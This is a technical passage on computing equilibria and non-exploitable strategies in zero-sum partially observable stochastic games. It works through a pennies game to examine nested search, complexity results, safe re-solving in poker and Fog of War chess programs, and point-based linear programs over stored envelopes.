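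$$\max g\;\le\;\text{highest bound}\;\le\;\hat g(\hat\beta^1)+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\;\le\;g(\hat\beta^1)+\varepsilon .$$

The inner search can often stop early. Suppose both players of the pennies game choose at the same stage, so that the payoff is $5(p-\tfrac25)(q-\tfrac25)+\tfrac15$ and the inner search is over $q$, the probability that player 2 guesses heads. At $p=5/6$, the inner search first tries $q=1/2$, which gives 5/12, and then $q=1/6$, which gives −11/36. It can stop there, without finding the best reply, $q=0$, which gives −2/3. The cell around $p=5/6$ has a width of 1/3, so its upper bound is now $-11/36+1/2=7/36$. The middle cell has a bound of 1/2, so the outer search will split that one next, however low the payoff at $p=5/6$ is. The outer search never has to return to the cell around 5/6, because 7/36 is less than the maximin value, 1/5.

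Buffet and colleagues need both players' rules, so they run the nested search twice. The first search gives player 2's reply to only one particular rule for player 1. In the pennies game, for instance, the best reply to $p=7/18$ is to guess heads for certain. To find a rule that protects player 2 against every rule player 1 could use, the solver runs the search again with player 2's rule in the outer loop.

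### The cost of certainty

In the original pennies game, player 2's action at the first stage has no effect on the payoff. The inner search therefore finds the right answer after one evaluation, but it must still rule out a better reply elsewhere, which takes 27 cells with a constant of 3 and an inner tolerance of 1/18. Without early stopping, the seven points in the table above would require $7\times27=189$ evaluations.

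Bachoc and colleagues use constant functions to show that certifying a maximum can take many more evaluations than finding one. Any point maximises a constant function, but certifying that a point is within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum takes about $(\lambda/\varepsilon)^d$ evaluations in $d$ dimensions, because a small bump could lie between points that are too far apart.

The number of dimensions grows quickly in a POSG. With two actions and two observations, a player has $4^3=64$ private histories after three stages, so its next decision rule has 64 free probabilities. If its earlier rules were all deterministic, only eight of these histories are possible. Splitting every axis into three would create $3^{64}$ cells, or about $3.4\times10^{30}$.

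Splitting one axis at a time avoids creating all these cells at once, but certification remains infeasible. Suppose the 64 histories are equally likely, the stage payoff is constant, and the tolerance is a tenth of the range of possible payoffs. Each evaluation then certifies only the rules for which $\sum_h|\Delta_h|/64\le1/10$. These rules have a volume of at most $12.8^{64}/64!$, or about $6\times10^{-19}$, in a cube of volume 1. Certification therefore needs at least $1.7\times10^{18}$ evaluations, and the inner search may need that many for each rule that the outer search tries.

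Each evaluation also requires the value of the next occupancy state, for which the solver has only an approximation. Buffet and colleagues store upper and lower bounds at the occupancy states they have visited and use the Lipschitz constant $\lambda_t$ to extend them to other states. An upper bound $u$ at the occupancy state $\omega$ gives the upper bound $u+\lambda_t\lVert o-\omega\rVert_1$ at any other $o$, and the solver takes the lowest such bound across the visited states.

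This approximation destroys the concavity of the stage payoff. Suppose the solver has stored the exact values of the pennies game at $p=0$, 1/2 and 1. Its upper bound is then

$$\min\big(3p-1,\;3\,|p-\tfrac12|,\;2-3p\big),$$

which has two peaks of 1/4, at $p=5/12$ and $p=7/12$, and drops to 0 between them. The true payoff has a single peak. Every stored point can add a dip of this kind, so a method that just climbs uphill could stop at the wrong peak.

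The 2020 paper proves that the complete algorithm finishes in finite time but includes no experiments. Two years later, four of its five authors, with Delage as first author, wrote that max-min optimisation of such bounds "would be intractable" and replaced the nested search with linear programs over stored strategies.

### Min-max problems without concavity or convexity

Results on general min-max problems suggest that a method cannot be efficient without concavity or convexity, though Delage and colleagues do not prove that the nested search is intractable. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) studies payoffs that are smooth, meaning that their slopes change at a limited rate, but need not be concave or convex. Deciding whether such a game has an approximate saddle point is NP-hard, even if the allowed error is a fixed constant.

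A less ambitious goal is to find a local solution, a pair of choices at which neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by moving a short distance. Such a pair always exists if the distance is short enough, but Daskalakis and colleagues prove that finding one is PPAD-complete, as is computing a Nash equilibrium in a general game. They also prove that any algorithm that can only query the payoff's values and gradients may need exponentially many queries.

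Finding a local maximum is much easier because each step uphill raises the value, and the value cannot rise forever. But with two opposed players, one player's step can undo the other's progress. Even in the pennies game, if both players keep following their own gradients, $p$ and $q$ circle the solution at $(2/5,2/5)$ without settling there.

The hardness proof by Daskalakis and colleagues is limited for stage games because it relies on constraints that link the two players' choices. In a stage game, each player can choose any decision rule whatever the opponent does. According to *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024), the problem with linked constraints is PPAD-hard even for bilinear payoffs if the two players have different constraints.

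Three papers in 2026 removed this limitation. Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) prove in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* that the problem remains PPAD-hard when each player freely chooses a list of numbers between 0 and 1. They build a payoff that encodes two PPAD-hard problems, so any local solution of the game solves at least one of them. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, by Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), extends the exponential lower bound on queries to these games. The bound holds even for algorithms with unlimited computing time between queries.

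The third paper, *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues, 2026), shows that the problem is hard even when each player chooses a single number. Finding an approximate point where following the gradient moves neither player is CLS-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm is unlikely. In the worst case, any deterministic query-based algorithm needs a number of queries proportional to $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$, so dividing the error $\varepsilon$ by 100 takes about ten times as many.

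The true stage game is easier than these problems because it is concave-convex, so every local solution is global. Bernasconi and colleagues note that for concave-convex payoffs, the number of queries needed is only polynomial in the number of variables and $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Each extra digit of accuracy therefore adds a limited number of queries rather than multiplying the total.

But a solver can use this advantage only if its approximation of $V^*_{t+1}$ preserves concavity and convexity, which the bounds in the 2020 proposal do not. The number of variables is also still a problem, since the 64 free probabilities at the fourth stage become 262,144 at the tenth. In addition, a single exact query requires the value of all the play that follows.

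## Why a correct value may come with an exploitable strategy

Even a solver that could afford all these computations, and found the exact value of every stage, might return a strategy that loses badly.

### How player 2 can lose 2 instead of 1/5

When player 1 follows its optimal rule in the pennies game, $p=2/5$, every guess is optimal for player 2 in the second-stage game. Suppose the solver records "always guess heads" for player 2. The two recorded rules, played against each other, give the correct value of 1/5, but player 1 can get 2 by always hiding heads instead.

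If player 2 guesses heads with probability $q$, player 1 earns $3q-1$ by hiding heads and $1-2q$ by hiding tails. The exploitability of $q$ is therefore $\max(3q-1,\,1-2q)-\tfrac15$.

| $q$ | Player 1's best reply | Player 1's payoff | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | tails | 1 | 4/5 |
| 2/5 | either | 1/5 | 0 |
| 1/2 | heads | 1/2 | 3/10 |
| 1 | heads | 2 | 9/5 |

Only $q=2/5$ is safe, and standard methods are unlikely to find it. The simplex method for linear programs returns a corner of the solution set, here $q=0$ or $q=1$. Interior-point methods tend towards the middle of the set, $q=1/2$. Deterministic optimistic optimisation also starts at $q=1/2$ and finds nothing better, because the second-stage payoff is the same for every $q$.

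The losses add up over a longer game. In the ten-stage repeated version, a player 2 who guesses heads for all nine coins can lose 18 instead of 1.8.

Histories with probability zero under the occupancy state cause a similar problem. Suppose player 1 can also drop the coin noisily, after which player 1 gets 5 if player 2 guesses heads and −1 if player 2 guesses tails. Player 2 would hear the noise and guess tails, so player 1 has no reason to drop the coin, and the value is still 1/5. But if player 1 never drops the coin, the history "heard a noise" has probability zero. Any reply to it is then optimal in the second-stage game, including guessing heads, which would let player 1 get 5 by dropping the coin.

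### Local and global consistency

Delage and colleagues call a strategy locally consistent if it is optimal in the rest of the game from a given occupancy state, and globally consistent if it is also part of an equilibrium of the whole game. Much of the poker literature calls global consistency safety. For player 2's guess, the two requirements are

$$\text{local: } q \text{ minimises } f\!\left(\tfrac25,q\right),\qquad\text{global: } q \text{ minimises } \max_p f(p,q).$$

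The local and global problems both have a minimum of 1/5, so the local problem gives the correct value. But every $q$ attains the minimum in the local problem, while only $q=2/5$ does in the global one. This is because the local problem holds player 1's earlier rule fixed, whereas the global problem allows for player 1 having chosen a different rule.

Buffet and colleagues wrote in 2020 that their nested-search algorithm provably finds an approximate Nash equilibrium in finite time. Finding one takes more than an accurate value. Delage and colleagues warn that a solver that simply joins the decision rules it found for successive stages may produce an exploitable strategy. A November 2022 notice on a 2021 follow-up by Dibangoye and co-authors lists safety among the topics that a later paper covers more clearly.

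### Storing whole strategies

Delage and colleagues store complete strategies for the remaining stages along with the bounds on the value. Each stored strategy of player 2 has a list of bounds on what player 1 could earn against it, one for each private history. In the pennies game, "guess heads" has the list $(2,-1)$, for hidden heads and hidden tails in that order, and "guess tails" has $(-1,1)$.

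At the first stage, player 1's linear program has one constraint for each stored strategy. The dual program gives each stored strategy a weight, and these weights form a lottery for player 2. In this game the dual is the same as player 2's program for the original payoff matrix, so the weights are 2/5 for "guess heads" and 3/5 for "guess tails". Each stored strategy is exploitable on its own, but this mixture is not, because the dual has a constraint for each thing player 1 could do with the coin, including things that player 1's optimal rule does only some of the time.

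In a longer game, a stored strategy can contain a lottery over strategies for later stages. To play it, player 2 draws one entry, follows its decision rule for one stage, then draws again from the lottery attached to that entry. Delage and colleagues also show how to convert the resulting strategy into an ordinary behavioural strategy.

The upper bound at the start of the game now limits what player 1 can earn against an actual strategy of player 2, and an actual strategy of player 1 guarantees at least the lower bound. When the bounds are within $\varepsilon$ of each other, neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating from these strategies. Delage and colleagues tested the method on the lopsided pennies game. They chose the payoff of 2 so that the solver could not find the equilibrium by luck if it used uniform strategies. The method took 5 seconds for four stages, about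 a minute for five and 8 minutes for six. The sequence-form program took 2 seconds or less on each, and it has no safety problem because it solves for all stages at once.

### Re-solving during play

Programs for very large games cannot store a complete strategy in detail, so they compute a rough one in advance and work out a finer one during play for the part of the game they have reached. If they assume that the opponent has followed a particular strategy so far, they can make the same mistake as the solver that always guesses heads.

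Neil Burch, Michael Johanson and Michael Bowling published a remedy in 2014. Before the part of the game to be re-solved, they add a choice for the opponent, known as a gadget. At each private history, the opponent can either play on or take a fixed payoff equal to what that history was worth against the program's earlier strategy. If a new strategy makes some history worth more to the opponent, the opponent would play on from there, which lowers the program's payoff in the game being re-solved.

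Suppose player 2's earlier strategy was $q=2/5$, which makes hidden heads and hidden tails each worth 1/5 to player 1. Player 2 now re-solves its guess, with weights of 2/5 and 3/5 on the two histories. If it always guesses heads, player 1 plays on after heads and gets 2, and takes the fixed 1/5 after tails. The average is 23/25, well above the 1/5 that player 2 could achieve with $q=2/5$. The gadget has broken the tie. In effect it imposes the constraints

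$$3q-1\le\tfrac15,\qquad 1-2q\le\tfrac15,$$

and only $q=2/5$ satisfies both.

An exact re-solve doesn't make a strategy more exploitable, but it may leave existing flaws in place. For example, if the earlier strategy was $q=1/2$, hidden heads was worth 1/2 and hidden tails was worth 0. The re-solve must then satisfy $3q-1\le1/2$ and $1-2q\le0$, so it can only return $q=1/2$ again.

DeepStack, which beat professional players at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, re-solves in this way at every decision. It keeps the opponent's values from the previous calculation and its own range, a vector of its contributions to the probability of each private history. It does not need the opponent's real strategy. Delage and colleagues explain that any equilibrium strategy will do, because the purpose is to check that the opponent has no reason to deviate from equilibrium.

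Re-solving to the end of the game would be too slow in the early rounds, so DeepStack stops after a few moves and uses a neural network to estimate what each private history is worth. These values are not unique. At $p=2/5$ in the pennies game, the values of hidden heads and hidden tails are $(3q-1,\,1-2q)$, which can be anything from $(2,-1)$ to $(-1,1)$. All of these pairs average to 1/5, but only $(1/5,1/5)$ comes from a safe guess. Delage and colleagues cite a view from the literature that this ambiguity does not seem to cause problems in practice.

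### Values on public beliefs

In 2020, Noam Brown, Anton Bakhtin, Adam Lerer and Qucheng Gong published ReBeL, a program that instead learns values for public beliefs. A public belief is the probability distribution over the players' private information that an observer could compute from the public events and both players' decision rules. In the pennies game, the public belief is the single number $p$, and its value is $\min(3p-1,1-2p)$.

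Computing a public belief requires knowing the decision rules, as if the players announced them. If player 1 had to announce its rule, player 2 could always guess heads at $p=2/5$ without harm, because it would hear of any switch to $p=1$ and guess tails. Without an announcement, player 2 cannot notice the switch.

ReBeL deals with this by searching with a version of CFR, picking one iteration at random, and continuing from that iteration's beliefs. In the pennies game, player 1's $p$ fluctuates around 2/5 during the search. Player 2 guesses heads in iterations where $p$ is below 2/5 and tails where it is above. Player 1's regret can vanish only if the guess is heads in two fifths of the iterations, so a random iteration gives a safe guess on average.

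Samuel Sokota and colleagues objected in 2023 that an equilibrium of the game with announcements need not be an equilibrium of the original game. They proposed removing the ties by regularisation, which adds a small reward for randomness to each player's payoff. Take entropy, a standard measure of randomness, with a weight $\alpha$. Player 2 then has a unique best guess for every $p$:

$$q(p)=\frac{1}{1+e^{(5p-2)/\alpha}} .$$

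With $\alpha=0.1$, the equilibrium of the regularised pennies game is $p\approx0.409$ and $q\approx0.393$. Each strategy has exploitability below 0.02 in the original game, and both probabilities approach 2/5 as $\alpha$ shrinks.

Escudie and colleagues accept that regularisation makes the solution unique, but argue that it may still be highly exploitable in the original game. They say that gradually reducing the regularisation helps in experiments but has no formal guarantee. The pennies game partly supports both views. As $\alpha$ shrinks, the exact regularised solution does approach a safe strategy, but player 2's guess becomes more sensitive to errors in $p$. At $\alpha=0.1$, an error of 0.01 in $p$, from 0.409 to 0.419, lowers $q$ from 0.393 to about 0.28 and raises its exploitability from about 0.015 to about 0.24. Making $\alpha$ very small is therefore risky for a solver that approximates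 $p$.

### Does the occupancy game have the same equilibria?

Researchers also disagree about whether the occupancy game, in which the moves are decision rules, is equivalent to the original POSG. Delage and colleagues hold that the two games have the same equilibria, but Escudie and colleagues hold that the occupancy game does not preserve this correspondence. Olivier Buffet and Jilles Dibangoye co-wrote both papers.

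The disagreement is about what the players of the occupancy game can see. In Delage and colleagues' definition, they never see the occupancy state, and a strategy is a fixed sequence of decision rules, as in the POSG. Every pair of strategies has the same expected payoff in both games, so the equilibria are the same. In the pennies game, player 2 has to choose $q$ without knowing $p$, and the only equilibrium choice is 2/5.

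Escudie and colleagues object that the planner in the occupancy game chooses rules according to the occupancy state, which neither player can observe. The objection fits the 2020 version by Buffet and colleagues, where moves are public and both players know the next occupancy state. Player 2's strategy can then be a function of $p$, such as "guess tails if $p>2/5$ and heads otherwise". This strategy and $p=2/5$ form an equilibrium, since player 1 can never get more than 1/5 against the strategy. But in the original game player 2 cannot see $p$, so the strategy reduces to "always guess heads", its guess at $p=2/5$.

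Each side is right about its own version of the occupancy game. The Bellman equation works with functions of the occupancy state, but players need strategies that do not depend on it. Delage and colleagues address this by storing strategies, which Escudie and colleagues call ad hoc bookkeeping. That objection concerns elegance more than correctness, because the stored strategies are proven safe. A year earlier, three of the four researchers who raised this objection had written in *ε-Optimally Solving Zero-Sum POSGs* that an optimal solution of the occupancy game also solves the original game, with bookkeeping to track the strategies.

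At NeurIPS 2025, Escudie and colleagues presented what they call a lossless reduction. In a lossless reduction, every pair of strategies keeps its expected payoff, the equilibria of the two games correspond, and no player gains or loses information. Their reduction gives each player a separate state, called an occupancy set, which contains every occupancy state consistent with that player's own past decision rules, whatever the opponent has done. The actual occupancy state is the only one in both players' sets.

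After the first stage of the pennies game, player 2's occupancy set contains every $p$ from 0 to 1. It is the same set whatever player 1 did, so player 2's guess cannot depend on $p$. Player 2 has to minimise the worst payoff over the whole set,

$$\min_q\max_{0\le p\le1}f(p,q)=\min_q\max(3q-1,\,1-2q)=\tfrac15,$$

and the only solution is $q=2/5$.

| Version of the game | What player 2's guess can depend on | Guesses that are optimal when $p=2/5$ |
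|---|---|---|
| Occupancy game with visible states (Buffet and colleagues) | $p$ | all |
| Occupancy game with unseen states (Delage and colleagues) | only player 2's own past rules | 2/5 |
| Occupancy sets (Escudie and colleagues) | only player 2's own past rules | 2/5 |

The 2025 paper requires a bijection, a one-to-one match, between the equilibria of the two games. This is too strict, because a strategy in the reduced game also specifies what to do at occupancy sets that the player's own rules never lead to. Suppose player 2's meaningless first-stage action is to press one of two buttons. Two strategies play identically if both press the left button and then guess safely, even if they would guess differently after pressing the right one. *An ε-Optimal Sequential Approach for Solving zs-POSGs* (Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye, 2026) requires only a surjective mapping, which allows several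 equilibria of one game to match a single equilibrium of the other.

The reduction is safe because it postpones the opponent's optimisation until the end. A player receives nothing before the last stage, when it gets the worst total payoff over all occupancy states in its set. Choosing decision rules one by one to improve this final payoff restates the original maximin or minimax problem, so the reduction does not make the problem smaller. Escudie and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning about entire occupancy sets is difficult.

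They prove that the best total payoff a player can guarantee from any occupancy set is the worst payoff that optimal play gives from any single occupancy state in it. For player 2 in the pennies game, that worst payoff is the largest value of $\min(3p-1,1-2p)$, which is 1/5 at $p=2/5$. But if a solver then chose player 2's guess at that one state, every guess would be optimal again. To find a strategy that guarantees the value, the solver still has to choose the rule against the whole set or keep track of what each strategy guarantees.

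### Fog of War chess and Stratego

The strongest programs for the largest games have weaker guarantees than any of these repairs. In Fog of War chess, players see only the squares their own pieces can move to, and win by capturing the king. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) describes Obscuro, the first superhuman program for this game. Obscuro beat the top-ranked human player by 16 games to 4, and scored 85.1% in 1,000 games against the best earlier program.

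Safe re-solving normally has to cover every position in the common-knowledge set. This is the smallest set such that both players know the true position is in it, both know that the other knows this, and so on. In two-player Texas hold'em, the set contains at most about 1.6 million combinations of hands. In Fog of War chess, it can contain $10^{18}$ positions, although a single player often considers only about a million possible. Zhang and Sandholm show two apparently unrelated positions that belong to the same set through nine levels of "I think that you think".

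Obscuro keeps a list of all positions that are possible given its own observations, and samples at most a few hundred of them for each move. It adds them to the game tree left over from its previous move, but drops a position from that tree if it can infer that the opponent knows Obscuro has ruled the position out. It then solves the resulting game with a variant of CFR+ while expanding the tree, and uses the ordinary chess engine Stockfish to evaluate new positions. It also includes a modified form of the 2014 gadget that weights the opponent's possible histories unequally.

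Zhang and Sandholm state that this method is not always sound in theory, because a position that the program drops could still affect the decision. They prove that, given unlimited time, their way of expanding the tree finds an exact equilibrium of any two-player zero-sum game, but the proof does not cover the dropped positions. Obscuro also plays the strategy from its solver's last iteration, although the convergence proof applies only to the average strategy.

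Obscuro's final choice of move also departs from equilibrium play. It considers at most the three most probable moves, and randomises between them only if it classifies its strategy as safe, which roughly means that the strategy guarantees at least the value the program estimated it could achieve before the turn. Otherwise it plays the most probable move. In the pennies game, always playing the most probable move would turn a safe strategy of guessing heads with probability 2/5 into always guessing tails, which has an exploitability of 4/5. Yet these limits help in chess, where Obscuro scored 70.2% over 1,000 games against a version without them. The two results are compatible because exploitability measures the loss to an opponent with exact knowledge of the strategy, and neither the other program nor the human champion had access to it, although the champion did have a night to study the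 first ten games before playing the other ten.

In Stratego, where players hide the ranks of their pieces, DeepNash reached expert level in 2022 through learning, without search during play. Its training method also uses regularisation and provably approaches an equilibrium if the program stores the probabilities for every private history exactly. DeepNash approximates these probabilities with a neural network, so the proof does not cover it.

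## Splitting a stage into two successive choices

Storing strategies makes a solver's output safe, but each stage can still take a lot of computation to solve. In the method of Delage and colleagues, the constraints of a stage's linear program represent player 2's possible decision rules. With two actions and 64 private histories, player 2 has $2^{64}$ pure rules (about $1.8\times10^{19}$), so the solver includes only those already encountered. Since 2024, Erwan Escudie and co-authors have used constraints that represent stored payoffs instead. In 2026 they also split each stage into two steps, which makes the linear programs smaller.

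### Updating the value at a sample of points

Point-based value iteration (PBVI) updates a value function only at a sample of beliefs about the state. *Point-based value iteration* (Pineau, Gordon and Thrun, 2003) introduced it for a single decision-maker who cannot see the state. The solver simulates play to collect beliefs, and for each one it stores a linear function that gives the expected payoff of a plan that does well there. The decision-maker could follow that plan from any other belief, so the function is a lower bound on the value everywhere. At beliefs outside the sample, the highest stored function approximates the value. The quality of the approximation depends on the sample, and *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs* (Pineau, Gordon and Thrun) later developed ways to choose informative points.

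For a zero-sum POSG, the points are occupancy states. The solver alternates between backward and forward sweeps. The backward sweep improves the stored value at each sampled state, from the last stage to the first. The forward sweep tries decision rules to find new states and keeps those far enough from the existing sample. The stored functions are meant only as lower bounds. HSVI also needs upper bounds to guide its search, so *ε-Optimally Solving Zero-Sum POSGs* uses PBVI instead. Solving the same game from player 2's side gives an upper bound, and the solver can stop when the two bounds are close.

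### A maximum of concave functions

With an opponent, one linear function per strategy is not enough, because player 2's best reply depends on the occupancy state. Suppose player 1 commits to a strategy for the rest of the game. Player 2 can then choose its reply at each private history $h^2$ separately, and some deterministic plan is always a best reply. Each such plan gives a vector $\alpha(s,h^1)$, the expected payoff from hidden state $s$ when player 1 has the history $h^1$. Let $\Gamma$ be the set of these vectors for player 1's strategy. Following the 2026 paper, call it an envelope. The strategy guarantees

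$$\mathrm{Val}_\Gamma(o)=\sum_{h^2}\min_{\alpha\in\Gamma}\sum_{s,h^1}o(s,h^1,h^2)\,\alpha(s,h^1),$$

which is concave in $o$ because it is a sum of minima of linear functions. Player 1 picks the best strategy, so

$$V^*_t(o)=\max_{\Gamma}\mathrm{Val}_\Gamma(o).$$

This is the max-of-concave form that Cunha and colleagues derived.

In the tiger game where neither player sees behind the door, let $b$ be the probability of treasure and $a$ the probability that player 1 opens. Player 1 gets $1-a$ when player 2 listens and $a(4b-2)$ when player 2 opens, and its guarantee is the smaller of the two. For a fixed $a>0$, this guarantee rises linearly with $b$ and then stays flat. The best $a$ depends on $b$, and for $b>1/2$ the highest guarantee over all $a$ is $(4b-2)/(4b-1)$. This function is curved, so an exact description needs infinitely many envelopes. A solver that has stored only $a=0$ and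 $a=1/2$ computes the exact value at $b=3/4$, but at $b=1$ it computes 1/2 instead of 2/3. Adding $a=1/3$ makes the value at $b=1$ exact.

An envelope gives a bound at every occupancy state, so the solver needs no Lipschitz penalty to carry values from one state to another. In contrast, each linear piece in Wiggers and colleagues' theorem is valid for only one conditional.

### One linear program for the whole stage

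Let $\Gamma_1,\dots,\Gamma_K$ be the envelopes stored for the next stage. For a vector $\alpha$ in one of them, let

$$q_\alpha(s,h^1,a^1,a^2,z^2)=\sum_{z^1}\sum_{s'}P(s',z^1,z^2\mid s,a^1,a^2)\,\gamma\,\alpha\big(s',(h^1,a^1,z^1)\big)+\frac{r(s,a^1,a^2)}{|Z^2|}$$

be the payoff one stage earlier, split by player 2's next observation $z^2$. Dividing the reward by the number $|Z^2|$ of possible observations ensures that it counts once in the sum over $z^2$. The program in the 2024 preprint is

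$$\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise}\quad&\sum_{h^2}v(h^2)\\
\text{subject to}\quad&v(h^2)\le\sum_k\sum_{z^2}w_k(h^2,a^2,z^2),\\
&w_k(h^2,a^2,z^2)\le\sum_{s,h^1,a^1}\theta_k(h^1,a^1)\,o(s,h^1,h^2)\,q_\alpha(s,h^1,a^1,a^2,z^2)\ \text{ for every }\alpha\in\Gamma_k,\\
&\sum_k\sum_{a^1}\theta_k(h^1,a^1)=1,\qquad\theta\ge0,
\end{aligned}$$

with one copy of each constraint for every combination of the histories, actions and observations in it. The variable $\theta_k(h^1,a^1)$ is the probability that player 1, at history $h^1$, takes action $a^1$ and then continues with the $k$-th stored strategy. Each inequality on $w_k$ covers one stored reply by player 2, so no constraint refers to a complete decision rule of the opponent.

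Escudie and colleagues also used this kind of program in their 2025 paper. It avoids the exponential list of rules but still becomes large. Suppose each player has 64 histories, two actions and two observations, and the solver has stored 100 envelopes of 50 vectors each. The program then has 1.28 million inequalities on $w_k$. Each can involve 128 of the variables $\theta_k(h^1,a^1)$, because the program contains a separate copy of player 1's rule for every envelope. The solver must solve such a program at every sampled state in every backward sweep, and the number of stored envelopes grows along the way. In 2026, Escudie and colleagues described this program as the main computational burden of their earlier method.

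### The intermediate occupancy state

Their remedy is to let the planner fix player 1's rule before it chooses player 2's. Between the two choices, the planner is at an intermediate occupancy state,

$$x(s,h^1,h^2,a^1)=o(s,h^1,h^2)\,\beta^1(a^1\mid h^1),$$

which adds player 1's current action to the distribution. The paper calls the ordinary and intermediate states together sequential occupancy states. Only the planning is sequential. In actual play both players still act at the same time, and player 2 never learns $x$.

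The split does not change the value. Define the value at an intermediate state as

$$W_t(x)=\min_{\beta^2}\big[r(x,\beta^2)+\gamma V^*_{t+1}(T(x,\beta^2))\big].$$

The expected reward and the next occupancy state depend on $o$ and $\beta^1$ only through their product $x$, so this definition leaves out nothing relevant. Maximising over player 1's rule then gives

$$\max_{\beta^1}W_t(x)=\max_{\beta^1}\min_{\beta^2}\big[r(o,\beta^1,\beta^2)+\gamma V^*_{t+1}(T(o,\beta^1,\beta^2))\big]=V^*_t(o),$$

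by the Bellman equation. Starting from a value of 0 after the last stage and working backwards extends the result to every stage. The first step has no reward and no discounting, so that each original stage counts once.

With the planner, player 2 replies to a known rule without seeing the action drawn from it. This gives player 2 no advantage, because the maximin and minimax values of a stage are equal.

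### Player 1's program

The intermediate value also has the max-of-concave form, with vectors $\alpha(s,h^1,a^1)$ that include player 1's action. For each stored envelope $\Gamma$, the solver finds the rule that does best against it:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise}\quad&\sum_{h^2}w(h^2)\\
\text{subject to}\quad&w(h^2)\le\sum_{s,h^1,a^1}o(s,h^1,h^2)\,\beta^1(a^1\mid h^1)\,\alpha(s,h^1,a^1)\ \text{ for every }h^2\text{ and }\alpha\in\Gamma,
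\end{aligned}$$

with $\beta^1(\cdot\mid h^1)$ a probability distribution for each $h^1$. It then keeps the best result over all envelopes.

Take the first stage of the original pennies game. Suppose the solver has sampled only the intermediate states for $p=0$ and $p=1$. Player 2's best guess is heads at $p=0$ and tails at $p=1$, which gives the vectors $(2,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. With both in one envelope, the program is

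$$\text{maximise }w\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\le3p-1,\quad w\le1-2p,$$

and its solution is $p=2/5$ with $w=1/5$. A matrix of the same two pure rules gives −1, because it records only the value at each rule. The envelope records player 2's replies, which determine the payoff at every $p$.

The solver still has to sample states where player 2 gives the important replies. If it had sampled only $p=1/2$, it would have stored only the guess of tails, and the program would then choose $p=0$ and return a value of 1. Storing the guess of heads in a second envelope would not help, because the solver takes the higher of two envelopes. The 2024 preprint therefore builds an envelope from player 2's replies at all the sampled states. Its proof that an update never overestimates the value compares values only at those states. One of its variants, which also discards sampled points, gave 1.17 for five-stage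 pennies, whose value is 0.8.

### Player 2's program

In the second step $x$ is fixed, so player 2's best later reply to each stored strategy is a matter of arithmetic. Let

$$C_k(h^2,a^2)=\sum_{z^2}\min_{\alpha\in\Gamma_k}\sum_{s,h^1,a^1}x(s,h^1,h^2,a^1)\,q_\alpha(s,h^1,a^1,a^2,z^2)$$

be the contribution to the payoff if player 2 takes action $a^2$ at $h^2$ and player 1 continues with the $k$-th stored strategy. If player 2 randomises, the probability $\beta^2(a^2\mid h^2)$ multiplies every term inside the minimum, so it can move outside. The total payoff $\sum_{h^2,a^2}\beta^2(a^2\mid h^2)\,C_k(h^2,a^2)$ is therefore linear in player 2's rule. Player 2 wants to minimise the largest of these totals over $k$. By von Neumann's theorem, the result is the same if player 1 first commits to a lottery $\lambda$ over the stored strategies:

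$$\text{maximise}\ \sum_{h^2}v(h^2)\quad\text{subject to}\quad v(h^2)\le\sum_k\lambda_kC_k(h^2,a^2)\ \text{ for every }h^2\text{ and }a^2,\qquad\sum_k\lambda_k=1,\quad\lambda\ge0.$$

The dual variables give player 2's rule. The published program writes out each minimum with extra variables and constraints but, as printed, omits the action index on those variables. Player 2 could then in effect choose a different action for each later observation. If one action contributes 0 and 1 after two possible observations, and another contributes 1 and 0, each action is worth 1 in total, but the printed program would return 0.

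The mirror-image pennies game, where player 2 hides the coin and player 1 guesses, shows how the lottery works. Suppose the solver has stored the strategies "guess heads", with the vector $(-2,1)$ for hidden heads and hidden tails, and "guess tails", with $(1,-1)$. Let $\lambda$ be the weight on "guess heads". At the stage where player 2 hides the coin, its program is

$$\text{maximise }v\quad\text{subject to}\quad v\le1-3\lambda,\quad v\le2\lambda-1,$$

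with one constraint for each side of the coin. The solution is $\lambda=2/5$ and $v=-1/5$, the value of the mirrored game. The dual solution has player 2 hide heads with probability 2/5.

### What the polynomial bound covers

With the same 64 histories and 100 envelopes of 50 vectors, player 1's program has 192 variables and 3,200 inequalities, and the solver runs it once per envelope. Player 2's program, in the form above, has 164 variables and 128 inequalities. The solver still handles the 1.28 million combinations of vectors, histories, actions and observations, but only as sums it computes before the optimisation starts.

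The single program chooses player 1's rule and the lottery over later strategies together, while the two-step method tests rules only against lotteries it has already found at sampled intermediate states, so each update can achieve less. Escudie and colleagues observe that their value estimates are sometimes lower early on but usually catch up, because each update takes less computation and the method can run more of them.

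The 2026 paper proves that one update takes time polynomial in the numbers of private histories, actions, observations, stored envelopes and vectors per envelope. The reduction from exponential to polynomial complexity described in its abstract is relative to a program that lists every pure decision rule. The 2024 program was already polynomial in the same quantities, and the 2026 paper calls its gain over the single program "structural rather than foundational".

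The bound is not polynomial in the number of stages. In the competitive tiger benchmark, each player has four actions and three observations, so the number of private histories grows by a factor of 12 per stage and exceeds five billion by the tenth stage. Sampling can reduce this number, because an occupancy state contains only histories that the chosen rules can reach. If all of a player's earlier rules were deterministic, 19,683 histories would remain at the tenth stage, but that number still triples with each stage. The number of envelopes needed for a given accuracy has no polynomial bound either.

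Private information causes this growth. In the 2024 preprint, the point-based solver finished 1,000 stages of the pennies game in two seconds when both players could see the state. The value was −999, or −1 per guess, because player 2 could see each coin.

The solver can keep the store small by pruning envelopes that are not the best at any sampled state, which leaves at most one envelope per sampled state. It can also prune sampled states that add little. Escudie and colleagues warn that the formal guarantees may not hold if the solver uses both kinds of pruning.

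### From values to a safe strategy

The two programs compute values, but the rules they return can still be unsafe to follow when choices tie. In the mirrored game, for example, all of player 1's guesses tie, and the safe one appears only a stage earlier, as the lottery $\lambda=2/5$.

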